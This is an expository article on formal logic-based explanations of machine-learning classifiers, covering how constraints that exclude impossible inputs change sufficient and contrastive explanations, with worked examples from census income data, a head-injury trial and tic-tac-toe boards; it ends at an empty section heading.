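# Input constraints and impossible inputs in formal explanations of classifiers

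## What a sufficient explanation guarantees, and over which inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as loan applications into "grant" and "refuse" or photographs into "cat" and "dog". Each input is a list of values, one per *feature*, such as an applicant's age or the brightness of a pixel. Formal explanation is the branch of explainable AI that uses logic solvers to prove which of those values are enough to determine the classifier's output. The proof holds for every combination of values the remaining features could take, including combinations that describe a pregnant man, a date in both May and June, or an image of pure static. If the classifier gives one of these inputs a different output, the explanation needs extra features to rule it out, even though nobody may ever submit such an input. Researchers have responded by adding *constraints*,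 which are formulas, sets of rules or learned tests that specify which inputs the proof must cover.

### Definitions

Write v for the input in question, f for the classifier and F for the *feature space*, which is the set of all combinations of feature values, whether or not they can occur. Let S be some of the features. A *completion* of S is an input that keeps the features in S at the values they have in v and assigns any values to the rest. S guarantees the output if:

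> for all x in F, if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v).

The full set of features always passes this test, because its only completion is v itself. A *sufficient explanation* is a set that passes the test but would fail if any one feature were removed, because some completion would then get a different output. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, call this an "abductive explanation" and give "prime-implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as synonyms.

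A *contrastive explanation* answers the opposite question, namely what would have to change for the output to change. It is a smallest-by-inclusion set C of features for which:

> some x in F agrees with v on every feature outside C and has f(x) ≠ f(v).

"Smallest by inclusion" means that no proper subset of C qualifies, though a different set with fewer features may. Impossible inputs affect the two definitions differently. A set of features is sufficient only if every completion keeps the output, so one impossible completion among millions disqualifies it if the output changes. A contrastive explanation requires one completion that changes the output, and the only such completion may be impossible.

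### A separated man and a decision list

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, illustrate the definitions with a classifier small enough to work through by hand. It predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and its data are a simplified version of Adult, a public set of US census records. The classifier is a decision list, meaning that the first rule to match determines the output:

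1. If Status = Married, predict at least 50k.
2. Otherwise, if Sex = Male and Relationship is not Husband, predict under 50k.
3. Otherwise, predict at least 50k.

The input is a man who dropped out of school, works in a service job for at most 40 hours a week, and has the status Separated and the relationship Not-in-family. Rule 2 matches, so the list predicts under 50k.

The six sample records given with the example contain four levels of education, three statuses, four occupations, four relationships, two sexes and three bands of working hours. Even with only these values, the feature space would have 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 members.

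The list outputs "under 50k" only through rule 2, which applies only when Status is not Married, Sex is Male and Relationship is not Husband. Fixing these three features at the man's own values meets those conditions whatever his schooling, job or hours, so all 48 possible completions are classified as under 50k. All three features are needed. If Status is left free, he is married in some completion, and rule 1 applies. If Sex is left free, the person is a woman in some completion, and if Relationship is left free, he is a husband in some completion; rule 3 applies in both cases. Every set that guarantees the output must therefore contain all three features, so {Status, Relationship, Sex} is the only sufficient explanation.

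The same three changes yield the contrastive explanations {Status}, {Relationship} and {Sex}. These are the only ones, because education, occupation and hours have no effect on the list, and any larger set that could flip the output would contain one of the three.

A sufficient explanation can be valid even when the classifier's prediction is wrong. One of the six sample records describes a never-married man in a blue-collar job who earns at least 50k. The list predicts that he earns under 50k, and {Status, Relationship, Sex} is a valid sufficient explanation for that prediction.

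### How a solver finds the explanation

Listing every completion is practical when there are 48, but a photograph has too many. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, search for a counterexample instead. They give a solver an encoding of the classifier, the fixed values of S and the condition that the output differs from f(v). If no input satisfies all three, S guarantees the output. If one does, the solver returns it as a counterexample. The method applies to any model that can be written as constraints in the solver's language. They tested it on neural networks, encoded as linear inequalities over real and binary variables.

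For neural networks, the natural tool is a *verifier*, a program that proves a property of a model for all inputs in a set or returns a counterexample. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) gives the example of a toy network with three input features. On the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so it predicts class 2. If features 2 and 3 stay fixed at 1 while feature 1 takes any value from 0 to 1, one of the hidden neurons lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives class 1 a score between 15 and 22 and class 2 a score between 46 and 55. These ranges do not overlap, so no value of feature 1 between 0 and 1 can change the prediction, and features 2 and 3 are a sufficient explanation.

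The general definition in Bassan and colleagues lets the free features move only within a chosen distance of their original values, whereas the classic definition lets them range over the whole space. This excludes completions far from v but still allows impossible ones. For example, if a network encodes one of two categories as (1, 0), a radius of 0.1 still allows (0.95, 0.05), which represents neither category.

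One successful check shows that S is enough, though S may contain features that it could do without. The standard remedy is deletion. Start with all the features, try to remove each in turn, and repeat the check every time. On the separated man the procedure makes six calls to the solver:

| Feature tried | A completion with the other output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Education | none | drop |
| Status | the man with Status = Married | keep |
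| Occupation | none | drop |
| Relationship | the man with Relationship = Husband, still separated | keep |
| Sex | a separated woman, not in a family | keep |
| Hours per week | none | drop |

One pass over the features is enough, because a counterexample to removing a feature remains a completion after other features are removed, so that feature could not be removed later either. The order in which features are tried can affect the result when several sufficient explanations exist. In an example from the 2019 paper, a model takes two integers and outputs 1 unless both are zero or less. For the input (3, 2), either number alone is a sufficient explanation, and deletion returns whichever it tries to remove last.

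The procedure makes one check per feature, and each check can be slow. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give the complexity of a single check as co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the general case. Finding the sufficient explanation with the fewest features is harder still and can take exponentially many checks. Most papers therefore use explanations that are minimal only in the weaker sense that no feature can be removed.

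### Why one strange completion lengthens the explanation

Sufficient and contrastive explanations determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that each sufficient explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and that each contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient ones. A hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a given family. The theorem adapts a result Raymond Reiter proved in the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems.

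Suppose that S guarantees the output and that some contrastive explanation C has no feature in common with S. The witness for C agrees with v outside C, and therefore on all of S, but its output differs. This contradicts the guarantee, so S must share a feature with every contrastive explanation. Conversely, suppose that S shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. Then the features outside S contain no contrastive explanation, so changing only those features cannot alter the output, and S guarantees it.

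For the separated man, the contrastive explanations are three single features, and the smallest set that contains all three is {Status, Relationship, Sex}. In the model with two integers, the pattern is reversed. Each number alone is a sufficient explanation, and the only contrastive explanation is the pair, because the output changes only if both numbers fall to zero or below. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a corollary that a feature belongs to some sufficient explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one.

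We can therefore trace a feature in an explanation back to the inputs that put it there. Relationship belongs to the man's explanation because {Relationship} is contrastive, and it is contrastive because of one kind of completion. When only Status and Sex are fixed, 192 completions remain, and the 48 that flip the output all describe a separated man whose relationship is Husband. An impossible input lengthens an explanation only if the classifier gives it a different output from the original. Another 48 completions describe a man whose relationship is Wife, which is at least as odd, but they don't lengthen the explanation because the list classifies them as "under 50k", like the original.

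In ordinary speech, a separated man is still a husband until the divorce, so only the way surveys record households could rule out a separated husband. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines "separated" to cover people with legal separations and people who live apart because of marital discord. Its interviewers use "husband or wife" to record how a household member is related to the householder, so a man who has moved out would not be recorded as the husband there. But a legally separated couple who still share a home would fit both definitions. The data format also allows the combination, because the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists Separated and Husband as values of two different features.

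The witnesses for the other two flips are more realistic. Changing only Sex gives a separated woman who lives outside a family, which is not unusual. Changing only Status gives a married man who is not in a family. This is unusual, though the official definitions include a category for married people who live apart because of a distant job or military service.

If the separated husband does not count, Relationship can be dropped from the explanation. We can exclude him by replacing "for all x in F" with "for all x in F that the constraint allows". People disagree about whether to do this, because the classifier does give him that output.

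### Where impossible inputs come from

Some impossible inputs exist only because of the encoding. Many models cannot take a category such as "month" directly, so engineers use one-hot encoding, which replaces it with twelve yes-or-no variables, one per month. Exactly one variable should be on, so only 12 of the 4,096 settings represent a month. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give one-hot encoding as one source of constraints.

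*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives a small example of how impossible inputs can distort an explanation. A model awards a bonus if the employee is male and has met their goals, or is female and has met their goals. The paper assumes for simplicity that every employee is exactly one of the two, so the model in effect rewards everyone who has met their goals. For a man who has met his goals, fixing only "goals met" still allows completions in which the employee is neither male nor female and gets no bonus. The sufficient explanation therefore has to include "male", which makes a harmless model look as if it favours men.

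Other inputs are logically impossible. Cooper and Bousdira also describe an adoption agency whose model has three features, which record whether the child is the same race as the first parent, whether the child is the same race as the second, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. If any two of these are true, the third must be too, so the three of the eight combinations with exactly two true are impossible. Gorji and Rubin add combinatorial objects, such as rankings and game positions, where most settings of the variables do not describe a valid object.

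When a constraint is a fact of nature, excluding impossible inputs depends on knowledge of the world. Cooper and Amgoud give the examples that men cannot be pregnant and that a road is wet if it rains. The second needs some care, since a road in a tunnel stays dry. They also mention a different kind of constraint, such as the rule that no two students share an ID number. That rule applies to pairs of inputs, so no single completion can violate it.

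People create similar exclusions through rules and conventions. Cooper and Bousdira imagine legislation that reserves a three-month parental leave for women, and Gorji and Rubin mention course prerequisites and drugs that doctors never prescribe together. Such combinations stay out of the data as long as people follow the rule, but a doctor can still prescribe the drugs together, and a parliament can change the law. The separated husband also belongs in this group, since a recording convention excludes him. In their proof, Gorji and Rubin treat all these constraints alike, assuming that each is hard and that an input violating it never occurs.

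### Rare inputs and the missing edge

For images, however, no combination of pixel values contradicts a definition or a law of physics, and a camera with a faulty sensor can produce static. Static is objectionable as a completion of a cat photograph because it looks nothing like the pictures the classifier was built for. Such an input is usually called *out-of-distribution*, meaning it is unlike the inputs the data source produces, though not necessarily impossible.

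Researchers disagree about what the term covers. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that some reserve it for classes absent from training, such as a frog shown to a model of cats and dogs, while others include familiar classes in a new style or setting. Absence from the training data is a poor test in any case, because training sets have gaps. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a collection of cats and dogs may lack some breeds, even though animals of those breeds are still cats or dogs.

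Gradual changes best show how hard it is to decide which images are in distribution. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports a neural network's accuracy on brightened test images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy at the four levels tested was 93.7%, 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. At the second level the images are visibly altered but the network still classifies four in five correctly, so it is hard to say whether they are in distribution, and no later level is a more natural cutoff. The paper concludes that only the training images are unambiguously in distribution. One could instead call a set of images out-of-distribution once accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold, but that definition applies to sets, and a solver has to accept or reject completions one at a time.

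Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even knowing the exact probability density of the data would not be enough to find the edge of the normal inputs. A common approach counts as normal a region that holds, say, 95% of the probability, but infinitely many regions do. For a bell curve, the region could be the middle, everything except the far right, or everything except a narrow band around the mean.

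Which region has the highest density depends on how the data are encoded. If z = g(x) is a reversible recoding, the density at z is the density at x divided by the factor by which g stretches volume around x. A recoding can therefore reverse which of two inputs has the higher density without losing any information. Replacing each value of a single continuous feature with its percentile makes the density flat, so that no input is less normal than any other. In high dimensions, the point of highest density can also be unlike typical samples. A standard normal distribution in D dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but when D is large almost all of its samples lie at a distance of about √D from it.

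A rarity cutoff also excludes some genuine inputs, which a rule like "exactly one month" does not. A constraint is *sound* if it allows every input that can occur, so a region with 95% of the probability is unsound by construction, because it leaves out one genuine input in twenty. Moving the boundary does not solve this where genuine inputs overlap with the ones to exclude, since, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes, error-free detection is then impossible in general.

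## Restricting the guarantee to possible inputs

Adding a constraint to the definition of an explanation takes one extra condition. Write κ for the constraint. A set of features S guarantees the output under κ if:

> for all x in F, if κ allows x and x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v).

The solver now searches for an x that agrees with v on S, satisfies κ, and has a different output from v. If there is no such x, S suffices. A *constrained sufficient explanation* is a set that suffices in this sense but would no longer suffice if any one feature were removed.

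In contrastive explanations, the input that flips the output must also satisfy κ. The original input v must satisfy κ too. Otherwise, fixing every feature would leave no allowed completion, and the test would pass with no inputs to check.

Cooper and Marques-Silva gave both definitions in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (2021), which is mainly about computing time. At about the same time, Gorji and Rubin worked out the theory of the first definition for classifiers with yes-or-no features in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (2022), the conference version of their 2021 paper. Yu and colleagues then extended the theory to any classifier that a solver can reason about.

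### The separated man under two rules

The decision list from the census example predicts under 50k for a separated man who is not in a family, and its only ordinary sufficient explanation is {Status, Relationship, Sex}. Yu and colleagues take two rules from the sample records:

- r1: if Sex = Male and Relationship = Not-in-family, then Status = Separated.
- r2: if Relationship = Husband, then Status = Married.

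Both rules hold in all six records, although any bachelor who lives alone would break r1.

Status was in the explanation because of one kind of completion, the married man who is not in a family. r1 excludes that completion, so Status drops out. Relationship stays because r1 does not exclude separated husbands, and the list still predicts at least 50k for them. The explanation under r1 is {Relationship, Sex}.

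With r2 alone, the explanation is instead {Status, Sex}. The rule forbids the separated husband, which was the only reason for including Relationship, but it allows the married man outside a family.

With both rules in place, either status or relationship can be removed, but not both, so {Sex} alone is not enough. If both features are free, the man may be a married husband, which both rules allow, and the list predicts at least 50k for him.

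| Constraint | Sufficient explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| none | {Status, Relationship, Sex} | {Status}, {Relationship}, {Sex} |
| r1 | {Relationship, Sex} | {Relationship}, {Sex} |
| r2 | {Status, Sex} | {Status}, {Sex} |
| r1 and r2 | {Relationship, Sex}, {Status, Sex} | {Sex}, {Status, Relationship} |

Under both rules, changing only the man's status or only his relationship can no longer flip the prediction. He has to become both married and a husband. Yu and colleagues list {Status, Relationship} as a contrastive explanation under r1 alone, but it is not minimal under that rule, because changing only his relationship, which makes him a separated husband, already flips the prediction. Only r2 forbids that combination.

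In every row, the sufficient explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Yu and colleagues prove that this duality holds under any constraint that v satisfies. The proof is the earlier argument with "completion" replaced by "allowed completion".

The shorter explanations hold only for inputs that the rules allow. For example, "The list predicts under 50k for any man who is not in a family" is true for the inputs that r1 allows, but not for all inputs, because the list gives the other output for a married man who is not in a family. Someone who is given {Relationship, Sex} without r1 will read it as a stronger claim than the solver proved.

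### A classifier with gaps

Gorji and Rubin do not start from the query. They first ask what a good definition should do, and set four requirements:

1. Explanations should depend on which inputs the classifier accepts and which the constraint allows, and not on how anyone writes either of them down.
2. The classifier's outputs on forbidden inputs should make no difference.
3. With no constraint, the definition should give the ordinary sufficient explanations.
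4. An explanation should not repeat what the constraint already implies.

The ordinary definition violates the second requirement, as an example with two yes-or-no features shows. Suppose X₁ implies X₂, so the input (1, 0) cannot occur. The classifier F below comes from Gorji and Rubin, and G differs from F only on (1, 0).

| X₁ | X₂ | Can it occur? | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
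| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the ordinary explanation under F is {X₁, X₂}, because fixing X₁ alone allows the completion (1, 0), which F rejects. Under G, {X₁} is enough. The explanations differ even though nobody using the two classifiers could tell them apart.

Gorji and Rubin address this by treating the classifier as a *partial function*, which has no output on forbidden inputs. An explanation may cover inputs with no output, but not inputs with the opposite output. For (1, 1), fixing X₁ at 1 covers (1, 1), which has output 1, and (1, 0), which has no output, so {X₁} suffices for both F and G. Engineers have simplified circuits this way since the 1950s, letting the output be either 0 or 1 wherever it does not matter.

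Existing programs for computing explanations expect a classifier that is defined on every input, so forbidden inputs must be given an output too. Let φ be a formula that is true of exactly the inputs the classifier accepts, and suppose that the classifier accepts v. Gorji and Rubin prove that the constrained explanations are exactly the ordinary explanations of the formula κ → φ, which means "if the constraint allows the input, the classifier accepts it". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so κ → φ holds for every forbidden input as well as every accepted one. S suffices under κ when each of its completions is either forbidden or accepted, and therefore when κ → φ holds for all of them.

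If the classifier rejects v, the formula becomes κ → ¬φ. In both cases, every forbidden input gets the same output as v, so it can never be a counterexample. The same substitution works for any constraint that a formula can express, including the rules of tic-tac-toe. Gorji and Rubin compile κ → φ into a decision diagram and pass it to a program written for unconstrained explanations. Yu and colleagues instead add κ to the solver's query, because such diagrams tend to grow very large as the number of features increases.

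### Why "and" is the wrong connective

Filling the gaps with rejections meets the first three requirements but fails the fourth, though it may seem more natural because a loan model should hardly approve an applicant who cannot exist. The formula to explain becomes κ ∧ φ, "the constraint allows the input and the classifier accepts it". This formula doesn't depend on notation or on what the classifier does with forbidden inputs, and it reduces to φ when there is no constraint. It fails the fourth requirement because an explanation must now prove that the input is possible as well as that the classifier accepts it.

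Cooper and Marques-Silva illustrate the difference with a medicine that doctors may prescribe to anyone with the flu except pregnant women. Alice has the flu and is pregnant, so she does not get it. With the implication, the explanation is that she is pregnant. With the conjunction, "pregnant" is not enough, because one completion is a pregnant man, for whom the formula is false. The explanation becomes "pregnant and a woman", although under the constraints being pregnant already implies being a woman.

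One-hot encoding makes this far worse. An explanation has to fix all twelve month variables to prove that exactly one is on, even if the classifier doesn't use the month.

Every input that satisfies κ ∧ φ satisfies φ, and every input that satisfies φ satisfies κ → φ. When a formula accepts more inputs, an explanation needs to fix fewer features to guarantee that the input satisfies it. Gorji and Rubin use this to show that, of the three formulas, the conjunction gives the least succinct explanations and the implication gives the most succinct.

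### Shorter, but not simply trimmed

The chain leads to their main theorem, that every ordinary sufficient explanation contains a constrained one. Let S be an ordinary sufficient explanation. All its completions keep the output, so the allowed ones do too, and S passes the constrained test. Removing features from S one by one, for as long as the test still passes, leaves a constrained sufficient explanation inside S. Gorji and Rubin had proved the theorem for yes-or-no features, and Yu and colleagues give this argument for classifiers of any kind.

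Gorji and Rubin illustrate the saving with a company that shortlists graduates for interviews. The classifier accepts anyone who took Knowledge Representation together with Logic or Probability. It also accepts anyone who took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic. The university has three rules: every student takes Probability or Logic, Artificial Intelligence requires Probability, and Knowledge Representation requires Artificial Intelligence or Logic.

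A candidate who took all four courses has two ordinary explanations, "Knowledge Representation, Logic" and "Knowledge Representation, Probability". Under the university's rules, both reduce to "Knowledge Representation", since every student has taken at least one of Logic and Probability. For a candidate who took only Probability and Artificial Intelligence, the ordinary explanation is "Probability, Artificial Intelligence, no Logic". The constrained explanation omits Probability because every student who took Artificial Intelligence must also have taken Probability.

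The shortest constrained explanation is therefore never longer than the shortest ordinary one. Other constrained explanations can be longer, and deleting features from the full set can end at one of them. Starting the deletion from a shortest ordinary explanation avoids this, since deletion never adds a feature.

Nor does every constrained explanation lie inside an ordinary one. Yu and colleagues prove this with a majority vote among three voters, a, b and c, where 1 is a vote in favour and the motion passes with two or more. The input is (1, 1, 0), so a and b vote in favour, c votes against, and the motion passes. The only ordinary explanation is {a, b}. Now add the constraint "if c votes against, then a and b both vote in favour". Five of the eight voting patterns remain:

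| a | b | c | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The motion fails in only one of these patterns, (0, 0, 1), which differs from the input in all three votes. Fixing any single vote therefore rules it out, so {a}, {b} and {c} are each a constrained sufficient explanation. Trimming {a, b} can give {a} or {b} but not {c}. Finding all the constrained explanations therefore requires searching with the constraint in place, rather than shortening the ordinary ones.

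The explanation {c} also reads strangely, since it means that c's vote against the motion is enough to guarantee that the motion passes. It is correct under the constraint, because c votes against only when the other two vote in favour.

### Contrastive explanations grow

For contrastive explanations, the containment is reversed, so every constrained explanation contains an ordinary one. If changing the features in C leads to an allowed input with a different output, the same change flips the output in the full feature space, which includes that input. C may not be minimal there, but removing the unneeded features leaves an ordinary contrastive explanation. In the vote, the ordinary contrastive explanations are {a} and {b}, since either voter could defeat the motion by switching. Under the constraint, the only one is {a, b, c}.

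A constraint can also eliminate an ordinary contrastive explanation without leaving a larger one that contains it. Yu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reports whether a + b + c is odd or even, at the input (1, 1, 1), with the constraint a = b. Without the constraint, changing any one of the three features flips the output. With it, a and b have to change together, which never affects the parity, so {c} is the only contrastive explanation left. No contrastive explanation contains a, because any such set would also need c and so would not be minimal. They report that such cases did not arise in their experiments, where they always found a constrained contrastive explanation that extended an ordinary one.

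Those experiments used constraints mined from the training data. For each test input, the researchers computed up to twenty of the smallest explanations of each kind, with and without the mined constraints. The averages below are for decision lists on four public datasets, one about income, one about loans and two about reoffending.

| Dataset | Smallest sufficient explanation, without → with rules | Smallest contrastive explanation, without → with rules |
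|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 |
| Compas | 5.65 → 3.74 | 1.01 → 1.15 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.00 → 1.41 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 1.00 → 1.23 |

Boosted trees and binarised neural networks showed the same pattern on all four datasets, though the reduction in explanation size varied widely. The average smallest sufficient explanation fell from 7.51 features to 3.00 for a neural network on Adult, but only from 1.99 to 1.80 for boosted trees on Lending. Some single inputs showed much larger changes than the averages, with the smallest contrastive explanation growing from one feature to fourteen or fifteen.

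The theorems guarantee the direction of these changes, and the experiment shows their size. Without the rules, changing one well-chosen feature was almost always enough to flip a decision list's prediction. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the flips relied on combinations of feature values that do not occur. How many of those combinations really were impossible depends on whether the mined rules are true.

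### A patient with a head injury

Gorji and Rubin tested their method with a constraint that is certain to hold because it comes from the encoding. They used 6,945 cases with no missing values from CRASH, a large trial of corticosteroids for head injuries. They trained a decision tree to predict whether a patient would make a moderate or full recovery within six months, rather than die or be severely disabled. The tree was right for 75.69% of the patients in the test set.

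Five of the inputs are categorical: age band (7 values), eye response (4), motor response (6), verbal response (5) and pupils (3). One-hot encoding turns them into 25 yes-or-no variables, alongside six others that were already yes-or-no. The constraint requires exactly one variable to be on in each of the five groups.

For one patient with a favourable prediction, the researchers compared three explanations:

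| Where the explanation comes from | Explanation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The branch of the tree that the patient follows | eye 1, pupils 1, motor 5, not age 6, not age 7 | 5 |
| Sufficient explanation without the constraint | pupils 1, motor 5, not age 6, not age 7 | 4 |
| Shortest sufficient explanation with the constraint | pupils 1, motor 5, age 1 | 3 |

The first saving comes from leaving out the patient's eye response, which a sufficient explanation can do even without constraints. The tree tests the response, but the prediction stays favourable whatever the result. The second saving comes from the one-hot rule. A patient in age band 1 cannot also be in band 6 or 7, so the explanation can use the variable for band 1 instead of the two for bands 6 and 7. Without the rule, a completion could put the patient in bands 1 and 6 at once.

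Under the constraint, the four-part explanation remains valid and is also minimal. It applies to patients in any of the first five age bands, while the three-part explanation applies only to band 1. Gorji and Rubin see no basis for preferring either without further assumptions about what the reader wants, so they return both. The 2021 version of the paper reports eight constrained explanations for this patient, but all except two are rewordings. For example, "pupils 1" and "neither pupils 2 nor pupils 3" describe the same patients under the one-hot rule.

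The conjunction κ ∧ φ gives a single explanation for the same patient. That explanation fixes all 25 one-hot variables, including those for the verbal response, which does not appear in any of the explanations above.

To see whether this patient was typical, Gorji and Rubin compared the shortest explanations with and without the constraint over 109,120 inputs. The encoding permits 161,280 combinations in total, so these are presumably the ones for which the tree predicts recovery. Most already have an explanation of at most two variables, and the published histogram leaves them out. It covers the remaining 5,440 inputs, about 5%:

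| Size of the shortest explanation | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

The average falls from about 4.2 variables to 3.5. For this tree, the constraint clearly helps with the hardest cases, but there are not many of them. The histogram also counts each combination of input values once, however few patients have it, so it doesn't show how often a doctor would receive a shorter explanation.

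### Too loose or too strict

Few constraints are true by definition unless they come from the encoding, so a constraint can be wrong. One that allows inputs that never occur can make a sufficient explanation longer than necessary, while one that forbids inputs that do occur can make it false.

If the constraint is sound, the solver checks every real completion and perhaps some impossible ones. If S passes, the guarantee holds for every real input that agrees with v on S. The impossible completions may force an extra feature into the explanation, but they cannot make it false. An ordinary sufficient explanation is the extreme case, in which the constraint allows every input.

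If the constraint forbids an input that does occur, the explanation guarantees nothing about that input, because the solver never checks it. The input may match every feature value in the explanation and still get a different output. In the extreme case, the constraint allows only v itself. No counterexample can then exist, so an empty set of features suffices as an explanation, but that explanation applies only to v.

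When a constraint is tightened, every explanation under the looser constraint contains one under the tighter constraint. A false constraint can shorten explanations just as well as a true one, so a short explanation is not evidence that its constraint is good.

Cooper and Amgoud give an example with four yes-or-no features. The classifier outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if features 3 and 4 are both on. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the ordinary explanations are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. They then allow only the six inputs in a small dataset, where feature 2 is on whenever feature 1 is, so {1} becomes a sufficient explanation by itself. The input (1, 0, 0, 0), which is not in the dataset, matches this explanation, but the classifier outputs 0 for it.

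The choice between the two errors can depend on a single clause. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) compares the colours of a traffic light with the colours of a shirt. If a dataset contains red, yellow and green lights, it makes sense to assume that there are no others, so the constraint can require exactly one of the three. The same assumption is doubtful for shirts. "Exactly one of red, yellow and green" would forbid every blue shirt, and an explanation could then be false for a blue shirt. "At most one" is safer because it allows a shirt that is none of the three, while still forbidding one that is both red and green.

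For contrastive explanations, the opposite holds, and a constraint that is too strict is safer than one that is too loose. A contrastive explanation rests on a single changed input, which must be possible. If the constraint is too loose, the changed input may be impossible, and a person who asks what would have to be different gets an answer that nobody could act on. If the constraint allows only possible inputs but excludes some of them, the changed input is always possible, though a smaller change might also have worked.

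## Reasons that cite features the classifier never reads

A classifier *reads* a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output for at least one input in the feature space. Ordinary sufficient explanations contain only features that the classifier reads, but constrained ones can also contain features that it ignores, because the constraint may link an ignored feature to one that the classifier reads.

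Cooper and Amgoud show this with two binary features, f1 and f2. Their classifier outputs 1 when f1 is 0 and does not use f2. The constraint is that f2 must be 1 whenever f1 is 1.

| f1 | f2 | Can it occur? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |

For the input (0, 0), the ordinary explanation is {f1 = 0}. Under the constraint, {f2 = 0} is also an explanation, because (0, 0) is the only allowed input with f2 = 0. Cooper and Amgoud call this second explanation logically correct but superfluous. *Coverage-based explanations for classifiers*, a set of slides by Cooper and Amgoud (2022), gives a more familiar example of the same pattern. A classifier checks only for a bachelor's degree, and everyone with a master's degree has a bachelor's. An applicant with both can receive the explanation "has a master's degree", although the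 classifier never reads that feature.

Without a constraint, a minimal reason cannot contain a feature the classifier never reads. Suppose that S guarantees the output and contains an unread feature j. If we remove j from S, any completion of the remaining features becomes a completion of S when we reset j to its value in v. The completion of S has the original output, and so did the input before the reset, because the classifier does not read j. The smaller set therefore guarantees the output too, so S was not minimal. With a constraint, this argument fails because resetting j can turn an allowed input into a forbidden one. In the table, resetting f2 to 0 in the input (1, 1) gives (1, 0), which cannot occur.

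### Two reasons where one would do, and 253

Cooper and Amgoud also object to explanations that repeat another explanation for a smaller group. Their example is a classifier that outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, {woman} and {pregnant} are both constrained sufficient explanations. But {pregnant} is redundant, because the constraint excludes pregnant men and {woman} therefore covers everyone who is pregnant. Without the constraint, {pregnant} is still a sufficient explanation, but it is no longer redundant because it also covers pregnant men.

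The number of such explanations can grow exponentially. Take n yes-or-no features and a classifier that simply outputs the value of the last one. The constraint is that the last feature is on exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the other n − 1 are on, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For the input with every feature on, the only ordinary explanation is the last feature. Under the constraint, any ⌊n/2⌋ of the others also force the last feature on, and no smaller number does. The count is therefore:

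> C(n − 1, ⌊n/2⌋) + 1

For n = 11 this gives 253 explanations, 252 of which consist entirely of features the classifier never reads. For n = 21 there are 184,757 explanations. Cooper and Amgoud give the number as C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), which would be 462 for n = 11, but the sets come from only the first n − 1 features.

### An O that helps explain a win for X

Gorji and Rubin found odd explanations under a natural constraint, the rules of tic-tac-toe. They trained a decision tree on a public dataset of finished boards from games that X starts. The tree predicts whether X has three in a row and is right for 93% of the test boards. Each square has two yes-or-no variables, one for an X and one for an O. On the board they explain, X holds the whole top row, O holds the two bottom corners, and the other four squares are empty.

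Without a constraint, this prediction has eight sufficient explanations. One is that there is no O in the top-left, top-right, centre or bottom-middle square. This explanation does not mention an X, so the tree can predict a win for X without evidence that X has any mark on the board.

Gorji and Rubin first add the rule that no square holds both marks. A new explanation, "X in all three top squares and no O in the bottom-middle square", then replaces four longer ones. The last condition is there because of the tree, and is unnecessary in the actual game, since three in a row wins whatever is in the bottom-middle square.

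They then add the order of play as a constraint. X moves first and the players alternate, so X has either as many marks as O or one more. The 2021 version of the paper reports 46 explanations under this constraint, no two of them equivalent. In the one Gorji and Rubin label B, the reason for predicting that X has won is that the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty and the bottom-right square holds an O.

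They justify this by arguing that O has made too few moves to have won, and that the game cannot be a draw because the board is not full. This is right for finished games. With three squares empty, at most six are occupied, so O has at most three marks, one of them in the bottom-right corner. Every line through that corner contains an empty square, so O cannot have three in a row. If the game ended before the board was full, X must therefore have won.

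But the constraint as printed covers only double occupancy and the number of marks. It does not require the game to be over. A board with one X in the top-left corner and one O in the bottom-right corner satisfies both conditions and matches B, but nobody has won. The tree still predicts a win for X on this board because there is no O in any of the four squares in the first explanation. B can therefore be a correct explanation of the tree's output while Gorji and Rubin's reading of it, that X must have won, is false. For that reading to hold, the constraint would also have to require three in a row or a full board.

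### Preferring explanations that cover more

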